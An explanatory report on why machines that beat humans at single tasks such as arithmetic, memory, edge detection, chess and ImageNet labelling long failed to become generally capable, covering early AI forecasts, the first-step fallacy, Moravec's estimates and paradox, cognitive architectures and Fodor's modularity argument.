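# Why machines that beat humans at single mental functions long failed to become generally capable

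## What does it mean to beat humans at one mental function, and why was more expected to follow?

For most of the history of computing, machines surpassed people at particular mental tasks without gaining the broad competence people use in everyday life. Calculators multiplied faster than any clerk, databases held more names than anyone could memorise, and in 1997 a chess computer defeated the reigning world champion. Many observers saw these results as steps toward a machine that could do most of what a person can. No such machine appeared for decades, and researchers still disagree about why.

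### Terms

A component function is one mental operation that an examiner can test alone, such as adding numbers, recalling a list of words or finding the edges of objects in a photograph. A machine has a component win when it scores above a human baseline on one such function, or on one narrow task such as chess. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. The baseline may come from a world champion or from whoever was available to take the test, and "better than humans" is used in both cases.

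A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare machines with one another and with people. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), lists several language benchmarks on which the best machines had overtaken the human score. One is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a set of questions about short passages of text. The humans were typically workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short online jobs. The machines had only scored higher than those workers on those passages, but press headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell added that machines can score well on many such benchmarks by exploiting statistical patterns in the test material, without having the skill the benchmark is named after.

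General capability means competence across most of the tasks people do, including tasks the system was not built or trained for. An office worker who drafts a letter, spots an error in an invoice and then teaches herself an unfamiliar booking program has it. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI, describes generality as good performance across a broad range of tasks, as opposed to narrow specialisation. Breadth alone would admit a bundle of a thousand separate programs, one per task, which would be useless at the next task along. Hence the requirement about unfamiliar tasks. (Whether general capability amounts to intelligence is a further dispute, and the definition of intelligence has moved more than once.)

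This report uses two more terms for recent systems. A language model is a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable internal values) that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is an early example. A harness is the software around a model that determines what information the model receives and retains and what actions it can take. In a programming tool, the harness might give the model the relevant files, run the code it writes and send back the error messages. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a score may reflect the harness as well as the model.

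### Why researchers expected wins to add up

The expectation is as old as the term "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months working on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. They divided the problem into seven topics: programming computers in general, language, networks of artificial neurons, the efficiency of calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these in a summer. Computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory for the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the larger obstacle was that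 nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines available.

If intelligence is a list of describable features, each program that handles one leaves fewer to simulate. But the conjecture is only that each feature can be described precisely. It doesn't cover whether the separate simulations would work together. Some topics were also more widely useful than others. A machine that could form abstractions or improve itself could apply those abilities to everything else on the list, whereas a faster method of calculation would only improve calculation.

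Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of the field, had a better argument for expecting wins to accumulate. Conversable Economist's *1957: when machines that think, learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from an address that they wrote together and Simon delivered. They distinguished well-structured problems, which are explicit, numerical and solvable by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy, which have vague goals or no known procedure. Most executive decisions are ill-structured. Simon and Newell believed that people handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising options, and that computers could now do the same. Their evidence was a handful of programs: one proved theorems in logic, one learned to distinguish printed letters, one designed small electric motors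 for a manufacturer, and one played a fair game of checkers. Simon conceded that the examples were still very few. But he took them as examples of a single method, and if he was right, success in logic would be a reason to expect success in management.

On that basis he made four forecasts for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. After that, he expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. According to Mitchell's history of such forecasts, Simon declared in 1960 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967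 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

The ten years ended with no computer champion and no important new theorem from a machine. One of Simon's four predictions had come true, thirty years late, by the time he discussed the source of the chess forecast in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

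### Chess as the test case

Chess suited the argument because a program could not solve it by checking every possible game. To play perfectly, it would have to examine about 10^120 games, a number that Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes as larger than the number of atoms in the known universe. A player must therefore ignore nearly all the possibilities and consider only those that matter. Human masters do this by judgement, so it seemed that a machine that played like a master would need something like judgement too. Around 1959, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote a program designed to imitate the way grandmasters play, but it took more than an hour for each move.

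The approach that won at chess was search. At each turn, a search program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function, a formula that converts a position into a number, scores the positions at the far end. The program then works backwards and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. A faster program can search deeper. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess machine, a program of 1962 examined 1,100 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million, roughly 180,000 times as many. Deep Blue lost its first match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996. The engineers then improved its evaluation function and endgame databases, and hired more grandmasters as advisers. Deep Blue won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

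IBM then retired Deep Blue to the Smithsonian museum. The company credits it with contributing to later parallel computers, a research institute founded in 1999, and work in financial modelling, data mining and drug development. IBM is describing its own product, but even if its account is accurate, what carried over was a way of building hardware that checks huge numbers of possibilities quickly. None of these examples involved a chess machine learning to do something else, and Deep Blue's evaluation function had no use outside chess. *The 1997 chess game that thrust AI into the spotlight*, a news agency report published by Firstpost for the match's anniversary, found experts agreed that the match mattered as a symbol but left little technical legacy. The computer scientist Richard Korf told the agency that there was "nothing revolutionary" in the design. AlphaGo, which later mastered the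 board game Go, used neural networks and learned good strategies by playing against itself. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told Live Science for *What Is Intelligence?* that the hardware for such networks was not practical in the 1990s.

So Simon correctly predicted that a computer would win at chess, but he misjudged what the win would signify. A person who masters chess uses the same mind to read, plan and hold down a job, so observers who see someone play well reasonably assume the other abilities are there too. Deep Blue mastered chess without them.

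### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, had already pointed out that the step from being unable to do something to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. In the 1950s, researchers easily built a mechanical dictionary that replaced words of one language with words of another, and many made the mistake of concluding that full translation was close. Five American government agencies spent about $20 million on the problem over the following decade. In 1966, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that it saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

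The fallacy is to conclude from a program's early success at a task that more steps of the same sort will complete it. Early success shows that machines can do some of the task, but it is no evidence that the rest can be done the same way. Researchers solve the easy problems first, so the solved problems are a biased sample and a poor guide to the unsolved ones.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, went further. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he described the fallacy as the belief that the field has been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Bar-Hillel warned only that later progress would be harder, which implies continuing with the same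 methods and expecting delays. If Dreyfus is right, those methods may never lead to AI, and researchers should stop and find another.

Early failure is as poor a guide to what machines will later do as early success. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) ridiculed Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. An MIT chess program also beat Dreyfus himself. By 2022, computers could translate between any two of 200 languages, the AI researcher Yann LeCun told reporters in a story carried by Firstpost. That ability came from neural networks and not from dictionary look-up, so Bar-Hillel's warning about the first step was sound, but anyone who had read the stalemate of 1966 as a limit on machines was mistaken.

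### Mitchell's restatement and the case of GPT-3

Mitchell revived the argument in 2021 as the first of four fallacies that, in her view, explain why the field keeps swinging between confidence and disappointment. Her name for it is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop at which she presented the idea, glosses it as the belief that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards domain-general AI. She gave three examples of systems that people had hailed as a step of this kind: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. The unexpected obstacle each time, she wrote, following Dreyfus, has been common sense, the everyday background knowledge that people use without noticing it. (A companion fallacy in her paper concerns Moravec's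 paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hardest for machines.)

The third example drew the objections. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021), commenting in a forum thread on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But because GPT-3 was capable of few-shot learning, he thought it misguided to deny that it was a step towards general intelligence. If a user typed three English words with their French equivalents, then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would often supply the French. If the user typed different examples, the same network would continue that pattern instead, without retraining. To make Deep Blue play checkers, engineers would have had to write new rules for generating moves and a new evaluation function.

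*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021), an anonymous post on the discussion site LessWrong, tried to quantify the difference. Its author accepted that the first-step fallacy is real, and guessed that chess amounts to about 0.001 per cent of general intelligence and GPT-3 to about 1 per cent. Counted in factors of ten, GPT-3 is three steps above chess and two short of general intelligence. The author more or less admits that the figures are invented, and GPT-3 seems close largely because of the choice of scale. In percentage points, it would still have 99 to go. A more serious problem is that the calculation puts chess, GPT-3 and human beings on a single line, which Mitchell disputes. The review makes a smaller but more persuasive point that even the win at chess was slightly general, because its techniques carried over fairly easily to other problems that a program can solve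 by searching a tree of moves.

Ngo also complained, it seems fairly, that Mitchell treats the continuum fallacy too briefly for anyone to evaluate it. Her paper offers no test for telling a real step from a false one, and its conclusion lists how to measure progress towards general AI among the open questions. The comparison with Deep Blue suggests that a test might start by asking how much of a system its builders would have to replace before it could do something else. By that standard, GPT-3 was a different kind of system from a chess machine, and the far more general systems of 2026 descend from language models of its type. Events have gone against Mitchell on her third example, but the logical point still stands, because a few-shot learner's early successes did not reveal which tasks would take longest to master or what mastering them would require.

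### Four explanations

That the older wins failed to add up is a matter of record. Why they failed is harder to settle, and four explanations compete.

One explanation is a lack of integration, in that the functions did not pass information to one another or jointly control what a system did. A chess program, a mechanical dictionary and an edge detector might each be excellent, but nobody had built them to work together. On another account, each skill generalised poorly. Performance collapsed on cases unlike those the system was built or trained on, so there was less to combine than the scores suggested. It may also be that most of the parts were good enough, but one weak function limited the whole system however strong the others became. A fourth explanation is that engineers were collecting finished skills but lacked a general way of learning new ones.

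## What did machines still lack after passing humans at arithmetic, memory and vision?

According to all four explanations, a machine that had passed people at one component function still lacked something that people have. Arithmetic, memory and vision are good places to look for it, because machines famously beat people on a simple test of each, but those tests leave out a good deal of what people do in these areas.

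### Arithmetic

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did sums for a living. The United States Army employed computers to work out firing tables, which gave gun crews the right angle for a given distance, with allowances for wind, temperature and type of ground. Just before the Second World War, the group was a handful of civilians with desk calculators and one analogue calculating machine, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *ENIAC World Wide Web*. One trajectory took 12 hours on a desk calculator and 30 seconds on ENIAC, the Army's new electronic computer, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed*. Time magazine reported that at its first demonstration ENIAC worked out the path of a shell in less time than the shell would take to land.

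The human baseline here is a trained person with a mechanical calculator. Unaided people are far slower. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a person can carry out less than one arbitrary instruction a second when working as a computer does.

ENIAC carried out sums, but people had to decide which sums to do. Suppose 130 pupils are going on a trip and each bus seats 40. A calculator divides 130 by 40 and gives 3.25. Someone has to see that the problem calls for division, that the pupils' ages don't matter, and that the school needs four buses. For the firing tables, too, people chose the equations, decided to include wind, broke the calculation into steps, and set the machine's switches and cables to match. Several of ENIAC's first programmers had been human computers. When the machine took over their calculations, they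 moved to setting up problems for it, which it could not do itself.

Decades of faster arithmetic did not produce a machine that could decide which calculation a problem called for. Language models can now do this, but they learned it from text. Fast arithmetic did help in another way. Computers like ENIAC's successors can run any program, and every later system in this history, from chess machines to neural networks, consists of simple arithmetic and logic in enormous quantities. But people still had to work out what to build with it.

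### Memory

Most adults can repeat about seven random digits in order after hearing them. Even the earliest electronic computers could store more than that. They held a few thousand bytes (a byte is enough for one letter), by Moravec's account, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 held a trillion. Computers also reproduce stored data exactly, whether after a second or a year.

Digit span measures what a person can hold in mind for a few seconds, not how much they can store in total. Moravec estimated total capacity from the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, which probably hold most of what people remember. He assumed that there are 100 trillion synapses and that each stores about one byte, which gives 100 trillion bytes, a hundred times what the largest supercomputers of the day could hold. One byte per synapse is little better than a guess, but if it is anywhere near right,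 the machines of 1998 had beaten people at exact recall without matching the amount that people store.

How much new material people can remember also depends on what they already know, so the span can exceed seven when the digits mean something. Few people can repeat 149217891945 after one hearing, but anyone who notices the years 1492, 1789 and 1945 has only three things to remember.

Human memory also retrieves by relevance. A database returns the records that match a query, so somebody has to know what to ask for. A woman who smells burning while she reads remembers the pan on the stove without searching for it, and doesn't have to sort through everything else she knows about smoke. She forgets selectively as well. After a year of parking in the same garage, she remembers today's space but not the earlier ones. Her memories also change what she does, so after ruining one dinner, she sets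 a timer. A program can log the same error a million times and still run exactly as before unless a programmer has written it to respond.

Machines were still poor at selecting what mattered and acting on it, which was a more serious lack than not forgetting as people do. A machine with cheap storage can keep a record of all two hundred spaces where someone has parked, provided it can tell which is the current one, and people forget plenty that they badly want to keep. Databases took over payrolls, bookings and library catalogues, where a person can specify in advance what to look up. The web grew too large for that, but early Google ranked pages partly by counting the links people had made to them, so much of the judgement of relevance still came from people.

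### Finding edges

In vision, machines began with a much smaller function than seeing. A digital image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, or pixel. An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply, and a program can find it by subtraction. Here is a small patch of an image, dark on the left and bright on the right:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
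|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

An edge-detecting filter is a smaller grid of numbers, or weights:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

The program lays the filter over columns 1 to 3, multiplies each brightness by the weight that covers it, and adds up the nine products. The left column contributes −10 three times, the middle column nothing, and the right column 10 three times. The total is 0, so there is no edge. The program then slides the filter one column to the right. The left side now covers 10s and the right side covers 90s, so the total is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. The next step gives 240 again. The last position has 90s on both sides and gives 0. The program marks an edge wherever the total exceeds some threshold, such as 100.

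The same filter turned on its side, with −1s along the top and 1s along the bottom, finds horizontal edges. If *v* and *h* are the results of the two filters at a point, √(*v*² + *h*²) measures the strength of an edge in any direction. A computer can do this for a million pixels many times a second, and it measures each difference in brightness more exactly than any human could.

But the filter responds only to changes in brightness. The patch above might show the side of a white cup in front of a dark cupboard or the border of a shadow on a pavement, and the filter gives the same result for both because the numbers are the same. If the cup stands in front of a white wall, with 90s on both sides, the filter gives 0 at the cup's edge. People seldom mistake a shadow for a cup, because they use the rest of the scene and what they know about cups.

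Joining edges into a shape is a further step, and a machine can score highly on a test of it without taking that step. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to distinguish images containing a closed outline from images in which the outline had a gap. The network was right 99.95 per cent of the time and people 88.39 per cent. When the researchers changed the colour or width of the lines, the network did little better than chance. They also trained a second network that could see only small squares of the image, 33 pixels on a side, so it could never trace a whole outline. It still scored close to 90 per cent. In these images, a loose end on a short line appeared only when the outline was open, and a network could look for that instead. It is unclear whether the first network used the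 same clue, since it correctly classified some images that the second did not.

### Naming objects

Edge filters turned out to be a useful first stage in recognising objects. Neural networks trained for this task learn their own filters from examples, and many of the filters in the first layer detect edges and textures. Later layers combine the results, and the last layer outputs a name, such as "red fox".

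The main test of this ability was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010, an annual competition used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could offer five labels for each test image, and it made an error only if none of the five was correct. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.7 per cent in 2014, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). He, Zhang and colleagues then reported a rate of 4.94 per cent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which they believed was the first published result to beat the human rate of 5.1 per cent.

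The 5.1 per cent human error rate came from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, found that untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not know which of the 1,000 categories existed, so they relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The other practised on 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0 per cent. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who competed against an early network on this task, writes that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet" and that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds.

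The date when machines supposedly passed humans shifts by about four years depending on which people they are compared with. Against the second annotator, they would have done so in 2013, when the winning error was already below 12 per cent. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated a pooled error for 204 images that both people had labelled, counting an image as correct if either of them got it right. That error was 2.4 per cent, which no winner beat until 2017. The samples differ, so these dates are rough.

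The gap between 4.94 and 5.1 per cent was also tiny, amounting to two or three images in 1,500. In a sample of that size, luck alone can easily shift the human figure by half a percentage point. About five of the 1,500 images were also mislabelled. The 4.94 per cent result required six networks working together, because the best single network made 5.71 per cent errors on a separate set of images. Later in 2015, however, a network called ResNet reached 3.57 per cent, far enough below the human figure to avoid these doubts, and the textbook credits ResNet with the first win. The organisers retired the contest in 2017, when the winning error had fallen to 2.25 per cent.

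Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote that their result did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog. Most people can see that a komondor is a dog, but few can name the breed, so the test rewarded knowledge that people rarely need. The network missed 49 per cent of letter openers and 36 per cent of restaurants. In the earlier comparison, about a fifth of the 2014 winner's errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and the human annotator made no errors of that kind.

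Naming an object is only part of seeing it. A second task in the same competition required programs to name the object and draw a box around it. The lowest error rate in 2014 was 25.3 per cent, nearly four times the rate for naming alone. A person who sees a letter opener also knows roughly how far away it is and which end to pick up, but neither task tested that.

Better human baselines pushed the date back further. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues first recorded every label that could fairly apply to each of 40,000 images, and they trained five people to take the test. Only the newest models of 2020 equalled the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, which exclude animals and plants, people were still 4 per cent more accurate than the best model (and 10 per cent on a fresh set of images). *When does dough become a bagel?*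 (2022) reviewed the remaining mistakes of the top models and found that nearly half were acceptable answers that the labels had counted as wrong, but that 40 per cent were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

### Fragments and hidden figures

Some researchers looked for what the networks lacked by showing them reduced images. In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues took ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object, and reduced them step by step to smaller patches. They made five smaller versions of each patch by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If at least half the viewers could name the object in a patch, they tested its five versions on new people. They stopped when a patch was recognisable but none of its five versions was, and called that patch a minimal recognisable configuration. They tested 3,553 patches on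 about 14,000 people online, none of whom saw more than one patch from any picture.

People's recognition dropped suddenly when a patch that most could name was trimmed slightly. On the patches used to compare people with computers, this last trim reduced the share of people who recognised the object by 71 percentage points. For computer vision programs, including deep neural networks, the drop was only 14 points, and they were worse than people at recognising the minimal patches before the trim. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked. They suspected that the brain makes a first guess about the object and then goes back to check the details, whereas the networks they tested passed information only forwards.

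Funke and colleagues thought the comparison unfair because the minimal patches had been chosen from people's responses. The test therefore looked for a sharp drop in the machines' recognition at the point where human recognition drops. When the researchers repeated the search using a neural network's responses to find its own minimal patches, its confidence in the right answer fell by 99 percentage points at the last step. That drop is at least as sharp as the human one, although the human figure counts people and the network's figure measures a single program's confidence. The result still refutes the claim that machines are insensitive to fine detail, and it supports the finding that people and networks depend on different details.

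Newer systems such as vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, show a similar unevenness. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three of them 51 tests of the kind clinicians use with patients who have brain damage. The models were excellent at straightforward object recognition, but on more basic abilities they showed deficits that would be clinically significant in a person. Other researchers had reported trouble with, for example, the orientation of a line or one object partly covering another. These deficits did not prevent the models from recognising objects, although object recognition in people seems to depend on these basic abilities.

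*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine scattered cues into one figure. On the same 60 questions, GPT-5.5 named 18 per cent of the figures, two other models named 28 and 30 per cent, and people named 67 per cent. GPT-5.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, and the human score comes from only two people, so it is no more reliable than ImageNet's was. Results varied widely with the kind of image. The best model scored 88 per cent on one kind, against a human average of 71 per cent, but only 18 per cent on another, against 89 per cent.

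### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec used image filtering to ask how powerful a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, was his starting point because researchers know fairly well what it computes. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each reports a change of brightness, an edge or a movement, in its own small part of the image. The retina does this about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each. A computer that matched the retina would therefore need

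10 million detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec then multiplied by the size of the brain. In the 1998 paper he took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. A year later he counted only the retina's image-processing layer, about 0.02 grams of tissue, and made the brain 75,000 times heavier. That gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded back up to 100 million.

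Moravec's estimate depends heavily on scaling by size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of how his forecasts had changed, he recalled that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and reached a tenth of the later figure. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper give a still lower estimate. It puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so matching the brain would take a million MIPS. By that estimate, the supercomputers of 1998 were already more powerful than the brain.

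Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate, and it played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the result seemed to fit the estimate. But nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply. By Moravec's own figures, people doing arithmetic use their brains with an efficiency of less than one part in 100 trillion. If efficiency can vary that much between tasks, almost any result at chess would have been compatible with the estimate.

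The calculation was a good forecast of hardware. Moravec predicted that a machine costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. Video game graphics cards sold in the early 2020s came close to that rate for a similar price, although they do simpler operations than those he counted. The estimate gives a rough idea of how much computing would be enough to match the brain, if the rest of the brain is about as busy as the retina and somebody has written an efficient program to do the same work.

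Computing power is not enough without a program. A 1,000-MIPS computer can't detect edges until someone gives it a filter or a way to learn one. Moravec could estimate how much computation edge detection needs because he knew what the retina does and had software that did the same thing. For memory, planning and language, no such software existed to measure, and the weight of brain tissue doesn't show what it computes.

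An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much can depend on software when the hardware stays the same. They trained a network of 30 layers twice, and changed only the rule for choosing its random starting values. A signal passes through every layer in turn, so if each layer shrinks it slightly, the losses multiply. The older rule made the starting values too small by a factor of √2 in each layer. Over 30 layers, that comes to 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. The network with the older rule learned nothing at all, while the one with the new rule trained normally. (It was still less accurate than a network with 14 layers, so the extra depth brought no benefit until other researchers' ideas, and ResNet's design, caught up with it.)

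In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec argued that machines still lacked the computing power for sensing. He allowed that computers might already be fast enough for reasoning and lack only the right ideas, but he called the same claim "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver more data every second than the computers of the time could handle. He also thought that better programs tend to arrive when the hardware permits them. A robot with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Hand-written rules worked best on the slow machines, and learning replaced them on faster ones.

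The history of ImageNet largely supports him. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that learning directly from images became possible with large amounts of training data, efficient programs and graphics chips. Computing power had been missing, but a faster computer would not have been enough without the data and the efficient programs.

### Moravec's paradox

For much of the 1970s and 1980s, robotics researchers used computers that ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). By Moravec's figures, such a machine could follow instructions more than a million times faster than a person but had only a thousandth of the processing power of a single retina. In 1988 he described what is now called Moravec's paradox, that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but hard and perhaps impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive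 things and move about.

Hans Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined animals' ability to see, move and avoid predators for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it slowly and badly. The older skills run without conscious attention, so they feel effortless, but nobody can describe how they work. Long division is hard for people, but they can write down every step and so program a machine to do it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks added that early researchers took intelligence to consist of whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and proving theorems, and did not count tasks like telling a coffee cup from a chair.

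If that is right, Simon and Newell's list of early successes was misleading because their programs did what people find difficult, and observers assumed that what people find easy would be even easier for machines.

Newell called the paradox a myth as early as 1983. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks it describes what AI researchers find worth working on and doesn't predict which problems will be hard. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a lamp is on, and many are impossible for both, such as forecasting next year's share prices. Neither kind makes an interesting research project. The remaining tasks tend to be easy for one side and hard for the other, regardless of how evolution shaped human abilities.

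Some evidence about vision also fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. Detecting edges is among the oldest things that eyes do, yet a program needs only nine multiplications for it. On ImageNet, the easiest categories included mammals such as the red fox, which animals have long had good reason to recognise, while the hardest included recent inventions such as hooks, water bottles and restaurants. When Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result from any entry for each category, machines were right on 97.0 per cent of natural things and 92.8 per cent of man-made ones. Moravec could reply that the age of the object doesn't matter, because people recognise a hook with the same ancient machinery they use for a fox. But his argument was about how hard it is to work out what that machinery does and write it down, and the networks learned to recognise foxes from labelled photographs without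 anyone doing that.

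## Did the parts fail to add up because they were not built to work together?

By the late 1990s, an ordinary office computer could multiply, store a small library and sharpen a photograph, but the programs for these tasks shared only a processor and a disk. The photo editor did not pass what it found in a picture to the spreadsheet, and a person had to decide when to open either program. According to the integration argument, machines had the separate functions, but those functions did not exchange information.

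The weak form of the argument is that the connections between functions greatly affect what a system can do, which few engineers would dispute. The strong form is that general capability appears only when nearly all the functions are in place and working together, and that a partial assembly is close to useless. If the strong form is right, decades of success at single functions could have been real progress toward general capability while producing almost no visible gain in it.

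### Newell's complaint about psychology

Allen Newell, who had made the forecasts of the 1950s with Simon, later worried that psychologists were also collecting parts that nobody could put together. He commented on the papers at a 1972 symposium, and his comments appeared the next year as *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*. The problem bothered him because he thought the experiments were excellent. Psychologists would discover an effect, such as the time people take to check whether a digit was on a short list. They would then ask an either-or question about it, such as whether people compare the digits one at a time or all at once. Newell listed 59 such effects and 24 such oppositions.

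In the parlour game Twenty Questions, the answers can pick out one object from about a million (2²⁰), because each yes or no halves the remaining possibilities. Newell saw no such narrowing in psychology. People can do the same small task by several methods and switch between them, so an answer that held in one experiment might not hold in the next. None of the experiments explained how people chose a method. They lacked an account of what Newell called the control structure, which determines what operation runs next and on what information.

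He suggested building complete models of how people do a task, including control. Researchers could study all of one complex task, such as chess, or write a single program to do many small tasks, such as all the items on a standard intelligence test. His complaint also applies to engineering, because a builder who copied all 59 effects perfectly would still not know how to connect them.

### Soar and ACT-R

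Newell spent much of the rest of his career on the idea of one program for many tasks. With John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom he developed Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed set of memories and processes to which programmers add knowledge for each new task. Soar keeps a description of the current situation in a working memory, and its knowledge consists of if-then rules. Any rule whose "if" part matches the situation can propose an action or rank one action above another. If Soar is planning a drive and no rule favours either of two possible roads, it treats this as an impasse and sets up the smaller problem of finding out which road is better, perhaps by simulating both. When it has an answer, it stores a new rule so that the same impasse doesn't arise again.

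ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, has separate modules for vision, hand movements, memory and the current goal. Each module can place one small item at a time in a buffer, and the central rules see only the buffers. One rule acts at a time, taking about a twentieth of a second, and its effects may include a request to memory or a movement of the eyes. The memory module ranks what it holds by how recently and how often the person has used it. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times since each past use, the basic strength of a memory is

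*B* = ln(*t*₁^−0.5 + *t*₂^−0.5 + …).

For a driver who has used the same garage for a year, the memory of today's parking space, now 8 hours old, contributes 1/√8, or about 0.35. Yesterday's, at 32 hours, contributes about 0.18, and one from 200 days ago about 0.014. Items in the other buffers strengthen the memories associated with them, so looking at the garage door also helps. This is a workable way to retrieve memories by relevance, which ordinary databases lacked. With it, ACT-R models reproduce human reaction times and errors in many laboratory tasks.

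Both architectures are integrated by design, but neither became generally capable. One of Soar's most impressive applications flew simulated aircraft in an American military exercise in 1997. It used more than 5,000 rules, which programmers had written with the help of experts, and few of those rules would be useful in a program for booking hotels. Soar could learn from its impasses, but only by working out consequences of the knowledge it already had. It had the integrated control that Newell had asked for, but people still had to supply most of its knowledge by hand.

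This is weaker evidence than it might seem against the idea that only integration was missing, because Soar and ACT-R mostly connected weak parts. For example, their models typically received a list of the objects on a screen instead of working from pixels. The strong parts built in the same decades, such as Deep Blue's search, were not connected to other parts.

### Fodor on thought that can draw on anything

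The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a reason to think that better connections between modules would never be enough for general capability. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception is modular, meaning that each perceptual system handles one kind of input and has little access to what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still appear to differ after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system doesn't use that knowledge.

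Fodor thought that the central processes, by which people form beliefs and decide what to do, work differently. Any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. A doctor puzzled by a patient's cough may explain it by remembering that the patient keeps pigeons, because dust from the birds can inflame the lungs. No one designing a module to diagnose coughs would have given it access to information about patients' hobbies. People also judge an explanation by how well it fits everything else they believe and how simple the resulting set of beliefs would be. No module could assess this from its own contents.

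A hundred modules form 4,950 pairs, and a determined team could perhaps connect them all. But ten thousand beliefs form about 50 million pairs, and the relevant combination may involve three or four beliefs at once. Fodor concluded that the more a mental process depends on everything a person knows, the less anyone understands it, and he doubted that this would change.

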